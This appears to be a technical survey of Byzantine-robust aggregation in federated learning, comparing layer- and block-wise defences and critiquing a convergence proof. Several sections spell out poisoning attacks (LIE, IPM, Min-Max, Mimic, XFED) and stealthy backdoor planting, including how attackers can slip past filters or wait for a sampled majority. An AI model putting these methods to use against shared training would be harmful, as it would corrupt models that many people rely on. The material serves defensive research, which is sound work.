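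A second experiment trained the language model ALBERT-large on text from Wikipedia, again with seven malicious machines out of 16. Some attacks raised the training loss substantially, but the model recovered in much less time than a new training run would have needed to reach the same point.

The method's robustness probably comes mostly from banning attackers. Clipping limits the damage until a validator catches the attacker, after which the remaining peers are honest and aggregation is easy. The method also requires all peers to have access to all the training data, which is reasonable for a public text collection but rules out hospitals or phones with private data, where nobody can recompute another client's gradient.

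### Accepting a client in some layers only

A server can also choose which clients to trust separately for each layer. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) does this with a method called LASA. The server first sets the smallest 30% of the entries in each client's gradient to zero. For each layer, it then calculates the length of each client's sub-vector and the share of its non-zero entries that are positive. It finds the median of each measure across clients and drops any client more than one standard deviation from either median (two for length on some datasets). It then averages the remaining clients' sub-vectors to get the update for that layer.

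Unlike layerwise Krum, this usually keeps many clients in every layer. A client whose second layer looks wrong can still contribute its first.

Xu and colleagues tested LASA with a quarter of the clients malicious. On IID CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 88.6% over eight attacks, compared with 85.7% for SignGuard, a 2022 method that filters whole gradients by length and sign. The geometric median reached 78.2%, Bulyan 71.3% and Multi-Krum 71.0%. Without an attack, LASA scored 89.0% and plain averaging 89.7%. LASA also beat SignGuard on non-IID data. In the most uneven setting (Dirichlet parameter 0.1), under the ByzMean attack, LASA reached 56.0%, SignGuard 51.9% and Multi-Krum 26.3%.

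An ablation, which switches components off in turn, shows that the two filters account for nearly all of the method's performance. Averaged over six combinations of dataset and attack, filtering by length alone gave 77.9% and filtering by sign alone gave 83.1%. Using both gave 86.2%, and zeroing small entries as well raised this only to 86.3%. Both filters worked by layer throughout, so the ablation doesn't measure how much splitting the gradients by layer contributed.

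The filters can miss some attacks. The sign test counts positive entries but ignores where they are. If half of a layer's entries are positive, a client can reverse the whole layer without changing its length or its share of positive signs. This may be why reversed gradients were the most damaging of the eight attacks for LASA on all three IID datasets, though the damage was small (86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against at least 88.5% under the others). The length test uses the ordinary standard deviation, which a single very large vector can inflate. One Byzantine client could send such a vector, and be rejected, so that its partners' moderately oversized vectors pass.

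### Counting suspicious layers

*Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses layers to decide how far to trust a whole client. In its method, FedRoLA, the server computes an index based on cosine similarity for each client in each layer. Malicious clients tend to have high values, presumably because they push in a common direction. The server flags every client whose index is at least 0.9. If that flags no clients, or at least half of them, the server discards the result and tries again with the threshold lowered by 0.1, until the threshold reaches zero.

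The server then counts each client's flags across the selected layers and singles out the clients with the most. An attacker with one flag fewer than its partner is therefore missed in that round. However, the server keeps a record over many rounds, and clients that it has often singled out are less likely to be included in the update. In early rounds, when the record is short, a separate discount reduces the influence of suspected clients.

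In the experiments, 32 of 128 clients were malicious and the server picked 32 clients at random in each round. FedRoLA detected 92.8% of malicious gradients and wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest ones, while the other defences averaged 67.3% and 33.4%. The gains in accuracy were smaller. On non-IID CIFAR-10 under the Min-Max attack, FedRoLA reached 61.0% accuracy with the better of its two indices, compared with 59.8% for FLTrust, which needs clean data on the server, and 56.2% for Multi-Krum.

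Yan and colleagues also ran FedRoLA with the whole model treated as a single layer, a comparison that would be useful for every block-wise method. Across five datasets and five attacks, cutting by layer improved accuracy by an average of 1.3 points with the index that needs less computation, but only 0.5 points with the better index. On CIFAR-100, the better index did equally well with or without cutting by layer. Most of FedRoLA's advantage over other defences therefore seems to come from the index and the long-term record.

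They then designed an attack against their own method, which changes selected coordinates while keeping the gradient's direction close to that of honest gradients. On CIFAR-100, the detection rate fell from 91% to 52%, but accuracy dropped by less than a point because a gradient that closely resembles honest ones also does less harm.

### Changing the weight of each layer

LEGATO, the 2021 method by Varma and colleagues, does not exclude any client. It builds on the observation that some layers are more sensitive to false gradients than others. In a pilot study, two of ten clients sent only random noise. The combined size of the clients' gradients then fluctuated much more from round to round in the biases of the first convolutional layer than in the weights of the large dense layer.

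The server keeps the gradients of the last m rounds, ten by default. For each layer it measures how much the combined size of the clients' gradients, relative to their total length, has varied over those rounds. A steady layer gets a high weight w and an erratic one a low weight. The server then replaces each client's sub-vector with

w · (current sub-vector) + (1 − w) · (average of that client's earlier sub-vectors)

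and averages the results over all clients. Erratic layers therefore rely more on the past.

If the same clients take part in every round, the order of averaging doesn't matter, so LEGATO's update for a layer is w times the current plain average plus 1 − w times the mean of earlier plain averages. This smoothing reduces random noise, but it doesn't limit how far a single client can pull the result. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to extreme outliers because it never rejects a gradient, and Xu and colleagues make the same objection.

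The experiments fit this description. In one, 11 of 25 clients sent the honest average multiplied by −0.001, an attack designed to defeat Krum. Krum failed. LEGATO did well, but so did plain averaging, because the attack only shrinks its steps to about 56% of their normal size. In a non-IID test, each client held a single digit from MNIST and four clients sent Gaussian noise. LEGATO clearly beat Krum and the coordinate-wise median when the noise had a standard deviation of 20. At 100, it only slightly exceeded the median, and only after 175 rounds.

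The server's running time is proportional to the number of clients, while Krum's grows with the square of that number. But the server has to store m gradients from every client. For AlexNet with 50 clients and m = 10, that is about 1.2 billion numbers.

### Aggregating only some coordinates

Block coordinate geometric median descent selects one block in each round and leaves the other coordinates for later. Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent*, introduced it to save time, because the geometric median is expensive to compute for long vectors. In each round the server does the following:

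1. It adds a stored vector, the memory, to every client's gradient (multiplied by the step size).
2. It gives each coordinate a weight equal to the sum of its squared values over all clients, and samples k coordinates with probabilities proportional to these weights.
3. It computes the geometric median on those k coordinates and updates only the corresponding parameters.
4. It averages the clients' values in the remaining d − k coordinates and stores the result as the new memory.

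The method relies on relatively few coordinates accounting for most of a gradient's length. The memory ensures that the rest is delayed and not lost.

In the experiments, the method was about three times as fast as the full geometric median and roughly as accurate. Without corruption, a network with 1.16 million parameters trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) reached 89.3% accuracy with the method and 89.0% with the full geometric median. When 40% of the gradients contained strong random noise, the scores were 88.3% and 83.9%. Under the same corruption on non-IID CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the method scored 82.8% and the full geometric median 79.5%, while the coordinate-wise median fell to 23.4%.

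Step 4 looks like a serious weakness because the memory is a plain average over all clients, including Byzantine ones. Suppose one client sends a huge value in every coordinate. The geometric median discards those values in the k sampled coordinates, but the rest enter the memory. In the next round, the server adds that memory to everyone's gradient. The geometric median can't remove an error that all its inputs share, so one client can do unlimited damage. Acharya and colleagues state that the method withstands corruption of just under half the gradients, and their experiments, which included gradients multiplied by −100, did not show this failure. For use against deliberate attackers, the method still needs a robust average in step 4.

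In *FL-PLAS* (2025), clients send the server only the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and keep their own final classifier. This is meant to stop backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's chosen label for certain inputs. The attacker's classifier, with its false labels, never reaches other clients. A poisoned feature extractor still could reach them, and the clients no longer share one complete model.

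### Whole clients or separate pieces

These methods differ most in what happens to a client that behaves well in every block except one:

| Method | Blocks | What happens to a client with one bad block |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | random | the server accepts or rejects its whole gradient |
| FedRoLA | layers | its whole gradient may count for less |
| LASA | layers | it can lose that layer and keep the others |
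| Layerwise Cosine Aggregation with Krum | layers | another client supplies that layer |
| ButterflyClip | one per peer | its pull on that part is limited, and a validator may get it banned |
| LEGATO | layers | the bad block enters the average |
| Block coordinate geometric median | sampled coordinates | the median limits it if sampled; otherwise it enters the memory |

If the server aggregates each block separately and concatenates the results, it can reject a client's bad block and keep the other blocks. This is useful when the bad block is a small part of a long gradient, because it may barely change a score computed over the whole gradient. A server that relies on such a score and accepts the client also accepts the bad block.

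Concatenated pieces may not fit together. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, u and v, outputs u · v times its input. Both weights start at 1, and the output should be twice the input. In local training, one honest client doubles u and another doubles v, so both clients' models are correct. If the server takes u from the first client and v from the second, the product is 4. If it takes them the other way round, the product is still 1, as it was before training. Averaging the two complete models gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is much closer to 2.

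Real networks can divide the same work between layers in many more ways, and clients diverge more when they train longer between rounds. García-Márquez and colleagues trained each client for ten passes over its data per round, which may be why cutting by layer so often reduced accuracy on non-IID CelebA-S. The risk of mismatched layers is greatest when the base rule picks a single client per block, as Krum does. LASA and ButterflyClip average over many clients in each block, so neighbouring layers come from largely the same clients.

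With concatenation, the server also judges each block without using what it learned from the others. A client that sends obviously bad gradients for nine layers can still contribute to the tenth if its gradient there looks normal. GAS and FedRoLA combine the evidence from all blocks, so they can reject a client that looks slightly suspicious in every block, even if no single block would justify rejecting it.

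A server can also do both, first rejecting whole clients and then applying a robust rule to the coordinates of the rest. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a different kind of client check. The server holds one labelled example per class and runs them through all but the final, decision-making layers of each client's model. It rejects the 30% of models that separate the classes worst and averages the others. On CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious clients using LIE, this gave 72.6% accuracy, against 48.8% for the trimmed mean alone.

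Wu and colleagues then designed an attack to pass the check, in which malicious clients train their models to spread all examples apart regardless of class. With mildly non-IID data, averaging the accepted models gave 22.0% accuracy. Taking the trimmed mean of those models instead restored accuracy to 72.3%, because models trained to pass the check had parameters far from the honest ones. With strongly non-IID data, the trimmed mean reached 65.8% and plain averaging reached 40.5%.

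## What do these methods assume about the attacker?

Liu and colleagues let Byzantine clients send anything, but they assume that honest clients form a majority, that the server knows f, and that the server is honest and sees every gradient. Their experiments also assume that attackers want to ruin accuracy, so they don't cover attackers who make hidden changes to the model. Most block-wise methods with a central server make these assumptions or weaker ones.

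### An honest majority

If half the clients are Byzantine, no aggregation rule can guarantee an accurate estimate of the honest average. Suppose 25 clients send 0 and the other 25 send 1. The honest average is 0 or 1, depending on which group is honest, but the server receives the same fifty numbers in both cases, so its output is wrong by at least a half in one of them. Splitting gradients into blocks doesn't change this, because the same problem arises in every block.

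The assumption concerns clients rather than the people controlling them, and where anyone can register, one attacker can create many clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) discuss two such attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, and point out that client verification may expose the fake clients. New identities also undermine methods that use information from earlier rounds, such as FedRoLA, which keeps a long-term record, and the method of Gorbunov and colleagues, which bans clients. GAS evaluates each round separately, so an attacker gains nothing by returning under a new identity, but the server also cannot make use of earlier detections.

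### When only some clients take part

Servers usually draw a random sample of clients for each round, and a small sample can contain mostly attackers even when the majority of all clients is honest.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments on GAS used a sampling ratio of 0.1, so the server drew 5 of the 50 clients. Ten of the 50 were Byzantine, which gives these probabilities for a round:

| Byzantine clients among the 5 | Probability |
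|---|---|
| 0 | 31.1% |
| 1 | 43.1% |
| 2 | 21.0% |
| 3 or more | 4.8% |

About ten of the 200 training rounds have a Byzantine majority, and a run without any is extremely unlikely. Some base rules lose their guarantees even without a Byzantine majority. Among five clients, Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 allows only one Byzantine client, and Bulyan's condition n ≥ 4f + 3 allows none. Krum therefore lacks its guarantee in 26% of rounds and Bulyan in 69%. In the tests with 15 Byzantine clients, the probability of a Byzantine majority rises to 15% per round. On FEMNIST, the server drew about 18 of 3,597 clients, and at least half of them are Byzantine in only about 0.4% of rounds.

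A Byzantine majority in a single round can do serious damage. If three of the five clients drawn are Byzantine and send the same vector, the coordinate-wise median equals that vector in every block, so all three attackers score zero. A server that knows there are three attackers then rejects three clients and averages the other two, both of which are Byzantine. The standard attacks do limited damage even then, because they send vectors designed to blend in. But colluding clients can count how many of them the server has drawn, so they could behave well until they hold a majority and then overwrite the model with an enormous vector.

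Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large a sample has to be. Write β for the Byzantine share of all clients, T for the number of rounds, and δ for the acceptable risk that the sampling fails at least once. A sample of m clients is large enough if

m ≥ ln(4T/δ) / D + 2, where D = −½ · ln(4β(1 − β))

with the fraction rounded up. D measures how far β is from one half, and it falls to zero as β approaches one half. For 500 rounds and a 1% risk, the formula gives 26 clients when 10% are Byzantine, 57 when 20% are, and about 600 when 40% are. These numbers don't depend on the total number of clients, so sampling is much less of a problem in a system that draws hundreds of clients per round from a large population.

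The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the GAS experiments it gives 53 clients, more than the 50 that exist. Only ten of those are Byzantine, so any sample of 21 must have an honest majority, and by direct calculation a sample of 19 would reduce the risk of a Byzantine majority over 200 rounds to about 0.2%. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues on FEMNIST, with 30 Byzantine clients out of 150 and 500 rounds, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, while the formula gives 57. They also proved that samples smaller than the threshold by more than a constant factor are unsafe for any method that draws clients uniformly at random.

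The server also has to set the number of Byzantine clients that the aggregation rule allows for in a sample, and the safe number is much higher than the average. In another experiment, 15 of 150 clients were Byzantine and the server sampled 26, so an average sample contained 2.6 attackers. Allouah and colleagues set the limit at 11 to be safe in every round. With GAS, this would mean averaging only 15 of the 26 gradients and typically rejecting eight or nine honest clients, which would remove much of the advantage of averaging nearly all honest gradients.

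Larger samples reduce this waste, but with diminishing returns. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, sampling about 200 per round is enough to bring the lasting error to the best possible order of magnitude. Allouah and colleagues also mention a 2023 method that uses clipping to limit the damage when attackers form a majority, but its analysis relies on all clients taking part in some rounds.

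### Knowing how many clients to reject

GAS, Krum and the trimmed mean all take f, the number of attackers, as an input. If the server's estimate is too low, GAS has to accept some attackers even when it ranks every client correctly. With ten attackers and an estimate of six, it accepts at least four. If the estimate is too high, the server rejects honest clients instead. Liu and colleagues found that misjudging f usually lowered accuracy by a few points.

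Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, distinguish informed defenders, who have information such as the number of attackers, from uninformed ones, who do not. They warn that uninformed defences often contain hidden assumptions. For example, a filter based on gradient length assumes that attackers change the length. The warning applies to LASA, which doesn't need to know the number of attackers but relies on false gradients having an unusual length or balance of signs.

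Yue and colleagues also consider attackers who split into groups, some of which send decoys to distract the server. When GAS is given the correct f, each rejected decoy leaves one fewer of the f attackers to do damage. When the estimate of f is too low, decoys help the attack by using up the server's few rejections, which lets their partners through.

### A server that sees every gradient

A dishonest server could ignore the aggregation rule and send out any model. Even an honest server may be a privacy problem, because gradients can reveal information about the training data. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the clients' gradients. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Each masked gradient looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the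 gradients together.

GAS can't work with only the sum of the clients' gradients, because it has to score each gradient and leave out the ones it rejects. Having a separate sum for each block doesn't help, because any false sub-vector is already mixed with the honest ones. Krum, the median and the other base rules have the same problem.

One compromise would be to use secure aggregation within small groups of clients and apply GAS to the group averages. This amounts to bucketing, with the same loss of robustness. Groups of two offer little privacy because each honest client's gradient is combined with only one other. With 50 clients in groups of five, however, ten attackers can corrupt all ten averages if there is one in each group.

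Another option is to split each gradient into random shares held by two servers that don't collude. The servers could jointly compute the scores without either seeing a gradient. But comparisons and square roots are slow in such protocols, and GAS needs 50,000 square roots per round with 50 clients and 1,000 blocks. Liu and colleagues propose neither option.

### Ruined accuracy or a backdoor

Liu and colleagues measured success by test accuracy, which can't reveal a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

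An aggregation rule that keeps the update close to the honest average also restricts backdoor attackers, but they may need only a small deviation. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *A Little Is Enough*, using the same idea as their LIE attack. They worked out how far a false gradient could stray from the average without standing out, then searched within that range for parameters that would teach the model the backdoor and disturb its normal behaviour as little as possible. With 20% of clients corrupted, they planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models without reducing accuracy.

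A backdoor's success depends heavily on how many false gradients the server accepts over time. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, used 875 training runs to study backdoors planted by several clients together. In every run, adding attackers raised the share of triggered inputs that got the attacker's label. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. In one setting, a single attacker that injected its update four times did nearly as well as four attackers.

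A backdoor can also outlast the attack. With one attack that Lian and colleagues reviewed, the backdoor still worked on 58% to 99.5% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds without an attacker. Honest gradients can repair lost accuracy after a bad round, but they don't necessarily remove a backdoor, because most honest clients have no data that triggers it.

### What the attackers know

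Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they see the honest gradients and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. The strongest attackers have both kinds of information, which is rarely realistic but useful for testing a defence. The weakest have neither, and estimate the honest average by computing genuine gradients on the data of the clients they control.

Hiding the aggregation rule from attackers may not help much. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attackers who could not see the honest gradients on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Their attacks reduced accuracy by 45.6 points when tailored to the server's rule and by 44.5 points when designed without knowing it. Differences between clients' data are a bigger obstacle for weak attackers, because the few clients they control may not be representative of the rest.

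Block-wise methods add a third piece of information, the partition into blocks. Liu and colleagues don't say whether attackers know it, and none of the attacks they tested use it. In their published code, the partition stays secret until the gradients have arrived.

Keeping the partition secret matters. Suppose an attacker adds a deviation of length L to the reference vector, spread evenly over 2,473 coordinates. If it knows the partition, it can choose coordinates that all lie in one of the 1,000 blocks, which gives a score of L. If it has to guess, the coordinates scatter over most of the blocks and the score is about 29L. The server can safely publish the partition once it has received all the gradients, provided it draws a new one for the next round. Methods that divide the gradient by layer don't have this protection.

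Keeping the blocks secret does not help against a change to a single coordinate, because the change adds the same amount to the score whichever block it falls in. Özfatura and colleagues built a sparse attack that concentrates its strongest changes in a few coordinates.

### Seven standard attacks

Write ḡ for the honest average and σ for the vector of standard deviations of the honest gradients, coordinate by coordinate. The usual tests draw on these attacks:

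| Attack | What a Byzantine client sends | Honest gradients needed | Collusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | −gᵢ, its own gradient reversed | none | no |
| Label flip | a gradient from training on false labels | none | no |
| LIE | ḡ + zσ | their mean and spread, or an estimate | yes, to make the estimate |
| IPM | −εḡ | their mean, or an estimate | yes, to make the estimate |
| Min-Max | ḡ + γv, within a limit on the largest distance | all, or substitutes | yes, to find substitutes |
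| Min-Sum | ḡ + γv, within a limit on the sum of squared distances | all, or substitutes | yes, to find substitutes |
| Mimic | a copy of one honest client's gradient | one | yes, to copy the same client |

Bit flip and label flip are the simplest attacks. In a label-flip attack with ten classes, the client might relabel class y as 9 − y and then train normally. Liu and colleagues tested the first six attacks but not mimic.

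In the LIE attack, Baruch and colleagues chose z so that enough honest clients would be farther from the mean than the attackers. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, the attackers need the support of s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients to form a majority. The attackers use the largest z for which a standard normal variable is below z with probability less than (n − s)/n. For 50 clients and 24 attackers, s is 2 and z is 1.75.

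For the ten attackers in the GAS experiments, s is 16 and the formula gives a z of about 0.47. Liu and colleagues used 1.5. The larger shift does more damage if it is accepted, but it is much easier to detect. With z = 0.47 and IID data, the false gradients would be less than half as far from the honest average as a typical honest gradient is. If the references are accurate, GAS would give the attackers the best scores and accept all ten. They would then shift the update by 0.12 standard deviations in every coordinate. This is slightly less than the sampling noise in an average of 40 gradients (0.16), but the shift can point the same way in every round and so add up. The harm depends on the size of the true gradient.

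*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that staying close to the honest average isn't enough, because the update can still point the wrong way. In **inner product manipulation (IPM)**, attackers try to make the inner product of the update and the true gradient negative. The angle between the two is then more than 90 degrees, and a step using that update tends to increase the loss. The danger grows late in training, when the true gradient becomes small but the noise remains. In the paper's example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

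The best ε for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues defeated the median with large reversed gradients and Krum with small ones. Their tests used CIFAR-10 and 25 clients, of which 12 were Byzantine for the median and 11 for Krum. A small ε does much less harm to a rule that averages many clients. If GAS accepted 30 honest gradients near the average and all ten attackers' gradients with ε = 0.1, the update would still point the right way, at about 73% of its normal length. To reverse it, the attackers would need ε above 3, which would put their gradients much farther from the honest average.

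**Min-Max and Min-Sum.** Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fix a direction v and search for the largest γ that keeps the false gradient within the honest spread. Min-Max requires that its distance from every honest gradient be no more than the largest distance between two honest ones:

max over i of ‖ḡ + γv − gᵢ‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Min-Sum requires that the sum of its squared distances to the honest gradients be no more than the largest such sum for an honest client:

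Σᵢ ‖ḡ + γv − gᵢ‖² ≤ max over i of Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Liu and colleagues based v on the standard deviations, so both attacks resemble LIE with a shift that adapts to each round. When data are IID and gradients have many coordinates, both limits allow a shift of about one standard deviation per coordinate. The false gradient is then about as far from the honest average as an honest one, so GAS has little basis for telling them apart. With non-IID data, the most unusual honest clients can widen the limits and allow a larger shift.

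Karimireddy and colleagues designed the **Mimic** attack for non-IID data, where copying one honest client gives its data too much weight. With IID data, it did not harm the robust rules they tested. GAS cannot distinguish the copies from the original because they all have the same score. If ten attackers copy a client with a low score, the server accepts all eleven identical gradients and rejects ten other honest clients. The copied client then determines 27.5% of the update instead of 2.5%. STRIKE also exploits differences between honest clients.

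### Attackers who do not collude

Most of these attacks require the Byzantine clients to share information in every round. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic in large systems. An attacker controlling 20% of a million clients would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls may detect the traffic. Mouri and colleagues instead consider malware that infects many devices but runs independently on each one. It can access only the device's own data and the global models the server sends.

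In their attack, XFED, each client first computes its honest update u. It then sends

u − μ · u/‖u‖

which moves u by a distance μ in the opposite direction. A second version uses the signs of u to set the direction. The difficulty is choosing μ without seeing other clients' updates. Mouri and colleagues estimate it from the changes in the global model between rounds, on the grounds that later in training these are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each coordinate, the malware takes the median change so far and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds can't distort. The length of the resulting vector is μ.

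With 20% of clients malicious and IID data, XFED reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points against Multi-Krum, 26 against the median and 51 against the trimmed mean. Only FLTrust, which uses clean data on the server, limited the damage consistently across datasets, and it still lost 9 points on CIFAR-10. Attackers can therefore do damage without colluding, although collusion makes some attacks easier. Independent attackers send different vectors, so they lose the advantage that identical copies have against Krum.

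Mouri and colleagues did not test any block-wise method. The lack of identical copies might help GAS compute its references, but XFED sets its shift to match the normal differences between honest clients, and GAS uses those differences to decide which clients to reject.

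## What do the proofs guarantee?

Liu and colleagues gave a proof that training with GAS ends near a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, with an error that shrinks as the number of blocks grows. Several steps of the proof do not hold as written, and the benefit of more blocks depends on assumptions that real gradients and attackers may not satisfy. Concatenating the base rule's outputs preserves its worst-case guarantee but does not improve it.

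### Measuring a base rule

The theorem for GAS covers any base rule that is (f, λ)-resilient. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, introduced this property. A rule A has it if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − average of S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S)

The server can't identify the honest group, so the inequality must hold for every group. If the honest clients all send the same vector, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return that vector. No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f).

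The coefficient κ of Allouah and colleagues is a stricter test, because it uses the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean. One unusual client can double the largest distance while hardly changing that average. A rule with coefficient κ is automatically (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2). For 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, these are the proven values with all constants included:

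| Rule | λ proved in 2022 | Best proven κ | λ that follows from κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 2.67 | 1.15 |
| Geometric median | 2.03 | 7.11 | 1.89 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.91 | 7.11 | 1.89 |
| Krum (slight variants) | 2.15 | 7.77 | 1.97 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 40 | none | 4.43 | 1.49 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.25 | 0.33 | |

The table's figures for Krum and Multi-Krum are upper bounds from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026). *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and these figures bound κ* from above. The paper also gives lower bounds of 1.5 for Krum and 1.33 for Multi-Krum, so the true values are still uncertain by a factor of three to five.

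They gave the first robustness proof for the version of Multi-Krum that computes the scores once. Liu and colleagues had already used Multi-Krum as a base rule in 2023. The 2022 list covers three of the six base rules in their experiments: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and RBTM, which amounts to the trimmed mean when there is a central server. It does not cover Multi-Krum, Bulyan or DnC.

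### What the theorem for GAS says

Liu and colleagues make four assumptions. In the notation used here, V and G² replace their σ² and κ²:

- An honest client's gradient is right on average, so its mean is the true gradient of the loss on that client's data.
- Its noise is limited: the expected squared distance from that mean is at most V.
- Honest clients differ by a limited amount: each one's true gradient is within a distance G of the gradient of the overall loss.
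- The loss ℒ is smooth: moving the parameters by some distance changes its gradient by at most L times that distance.

Each client takes a single step per round, with step size 1/(2L). In the experiments, by contrast, clients made between one and five full passes over their data. Proposition 1 then states, after rearrangement, that over T rounds

average of ‖∇ℒ(wᵗ)‖² ≤ e² + 16L · ℒ(w⁰) / (3T)

where e² is at most a constant times

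(V + G²) · (1 + (n − f + 1)/p) · (1 + λ² + 1/(n − f)) · f²/(n − f)²

The term with T vanishes over long training, leaving an error of e². The number of blocks p appears only in the second factor. With 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, this factor is 42 for one block, 1.41 for 100 blocks and 1.04 for 1,000. The factor can't fall below 1, so splitting the gradient into blocks does not remove the effect of dimension from the bound. If every coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ, then V = dσ², and the error still grows with d, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

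### How the proof works

The proof shows that attackers far from the honest clients are unlikely to have one of the n − f lowest scores, and then bounds the harm nearby attackers can do.

1. **Honest scores.** Resilience limits how far the reference can be from the honest average in each block. The bound on the mean squared distance is c²(2V + 4G²), with c² = 4λ²(n − f − 1)²/(n − f). The triangle inequality then limits an honest client's expected score in the block, and adding up p blocks gives an upper limit A on its expected total. The proof also finds an upper limit B on the variance of that total.

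2. **Byzantine scores.** If an attacker's deviation from the honest clients in a block is δ, its score there is at least δ minus the error of the reference. Adding up the blocks gives a lower limit C on its expected total, and an upper limit D on the variance.

3. **Separation.** Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity is more than t away from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t². The proof places a threshold between A and C. The server can accept a given attacker only if the attacker scores below the threshold or at least one of the n − f honest clients scores above it. These are n − f + 1 events, so the probability of acceptance is at most

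   (n − f + 1) · (√B + √D)² / (C − A)²

A and C are sums over p blocks, so (C − A)² grows with p². B and D grow only with p. The probability therefore falls in proportion to 1/p.

4. **Error of the update.** Attackers who still get accepted must be fairly close to the honest clients. There are at most f of them among the n − f accepted gradients, so they can shift the average by at most f/(n − f) times their own distance. The proof inserts this error into the standard analysis of gradient descent on a smooth loss.

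### Where the proof fails

**Independent blocks.** The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only if the terms are uncorrelated. Liu and colleagues assume that the block scores are independent because they assume that the coordinates of a gradient are. But a client computes all its coordinates from the same examples, so they are usually related. Attackers are a bigger problem because they can choose their vectors after seeing all the honest gradients. Those vectors influence the reference in every block, so the attackers can make scores in different blocks rise and fall together. The standard deviation of a total score can then be p times that of one block, instead of √p times as it would be under independence. In that case, the probability in step 3 no longer falls with p.

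Even if the coordinates were independent, the proof would give little support for splitting. It bounds the variance of a distance by its mean square. For d independent Gaussian coordinates and a fixed reference, the mean square is dσ², but the variance is only about σ²/2. The score of an unsplit gradient would barely fluctuate, so using more blocks would improve almost nothing.

The proof uses δ for two different measures of the attacker's deviation. Step 2 defines δ as the deviation within one block, but when the proof adds up the blocks, it multiplies δ by p and uses δ to mean the deviation of the whole gradient. The p block deviations add up to at most √p times the whole deviation, and to no more than the whole deviation if the attacker changes only one block. The claimed lower limit on the attacker's score is therefore too high by a factor between √p and p.

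Step 1 partly offsets this mistake by allowing every block as much noise as the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues do not correct both sides. If both are corrected, the result depends on how the attacker distributes the deviation. If it is spread evenly over the blocks, both expected scores shrink by √p and the argument still holds. If it lies in a single block, the deviation needed to guarantee rejection grows in proportion to √p, so more blocks weaken the guarantee.

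The final error bound is missing a factor of n − f. The quantity c² in step 1 is roughly 4λ²(n − f), which is 152λ² for 40 honest clients, but the final bound contains only λ². The proof first drops the factor when it bounds the variance of Byzantine scores, where it replaces c² with a fixed number. That number is large enough only if c² is at most 2, but even the smallest possible λ gives a c² of 9.5. A bound "up to a constant" may omit fixed numbers, but not a factor that grows with the number of clients. If the Byzantine share stays at 20%, restoring the factor makes the error bound grow in proportion to n.

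This is easy to repair if the base rule has a known κ. By a short calculation that is not in the paper, κ/2 can replace c², and κ doesn't grow with n if the Byzantine share is fixed below one half.

With no attackers (f = 0), the final bound is zero, but the line before it still contains V/n + G². The G² is unnecessary because the differences between clients cancel when the server averages all of them. The bound should keep V/n, however, because the average of n noisy gradients is still noisy. A constant can absorb the lost term when attackers are a fixed share of the clients, but not when there are only a few attackers among very many clients.

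The proof makes two assumptions about attackers that a Byzantine client need not satisfy, since it may send anything. Step 3 applies Chebyshev's inequality to the attackers as well, which requires their gradients to have limited variance. A later step assumes that the deviations of accepted attackers are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues justify this second assumption by the Gaussian distribution of honest gradients.

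It is also worth working out which attackers the proof would exclude if every step were correct. With IID data, G is zero and a typical honest gradient is about √V away from the true gradient. Even with unlimited blocks, the proof guarantees rejection only beyond

(1 + 1/√(n − f) + 2√2 · c) · √V

For 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, this is 76 times √V with Krum's λ from 2022, and 9.9 times √V with the smallest λ any rule could have. Replacing c² by κ/2 lowers the figure to 5.4 for Multi-Krum. The LIE attack in the experiments used a shift of 1.5. The theorem therefore does not explain why GAS rejects such attackers, and at best limits the damage if GAS accepts them.

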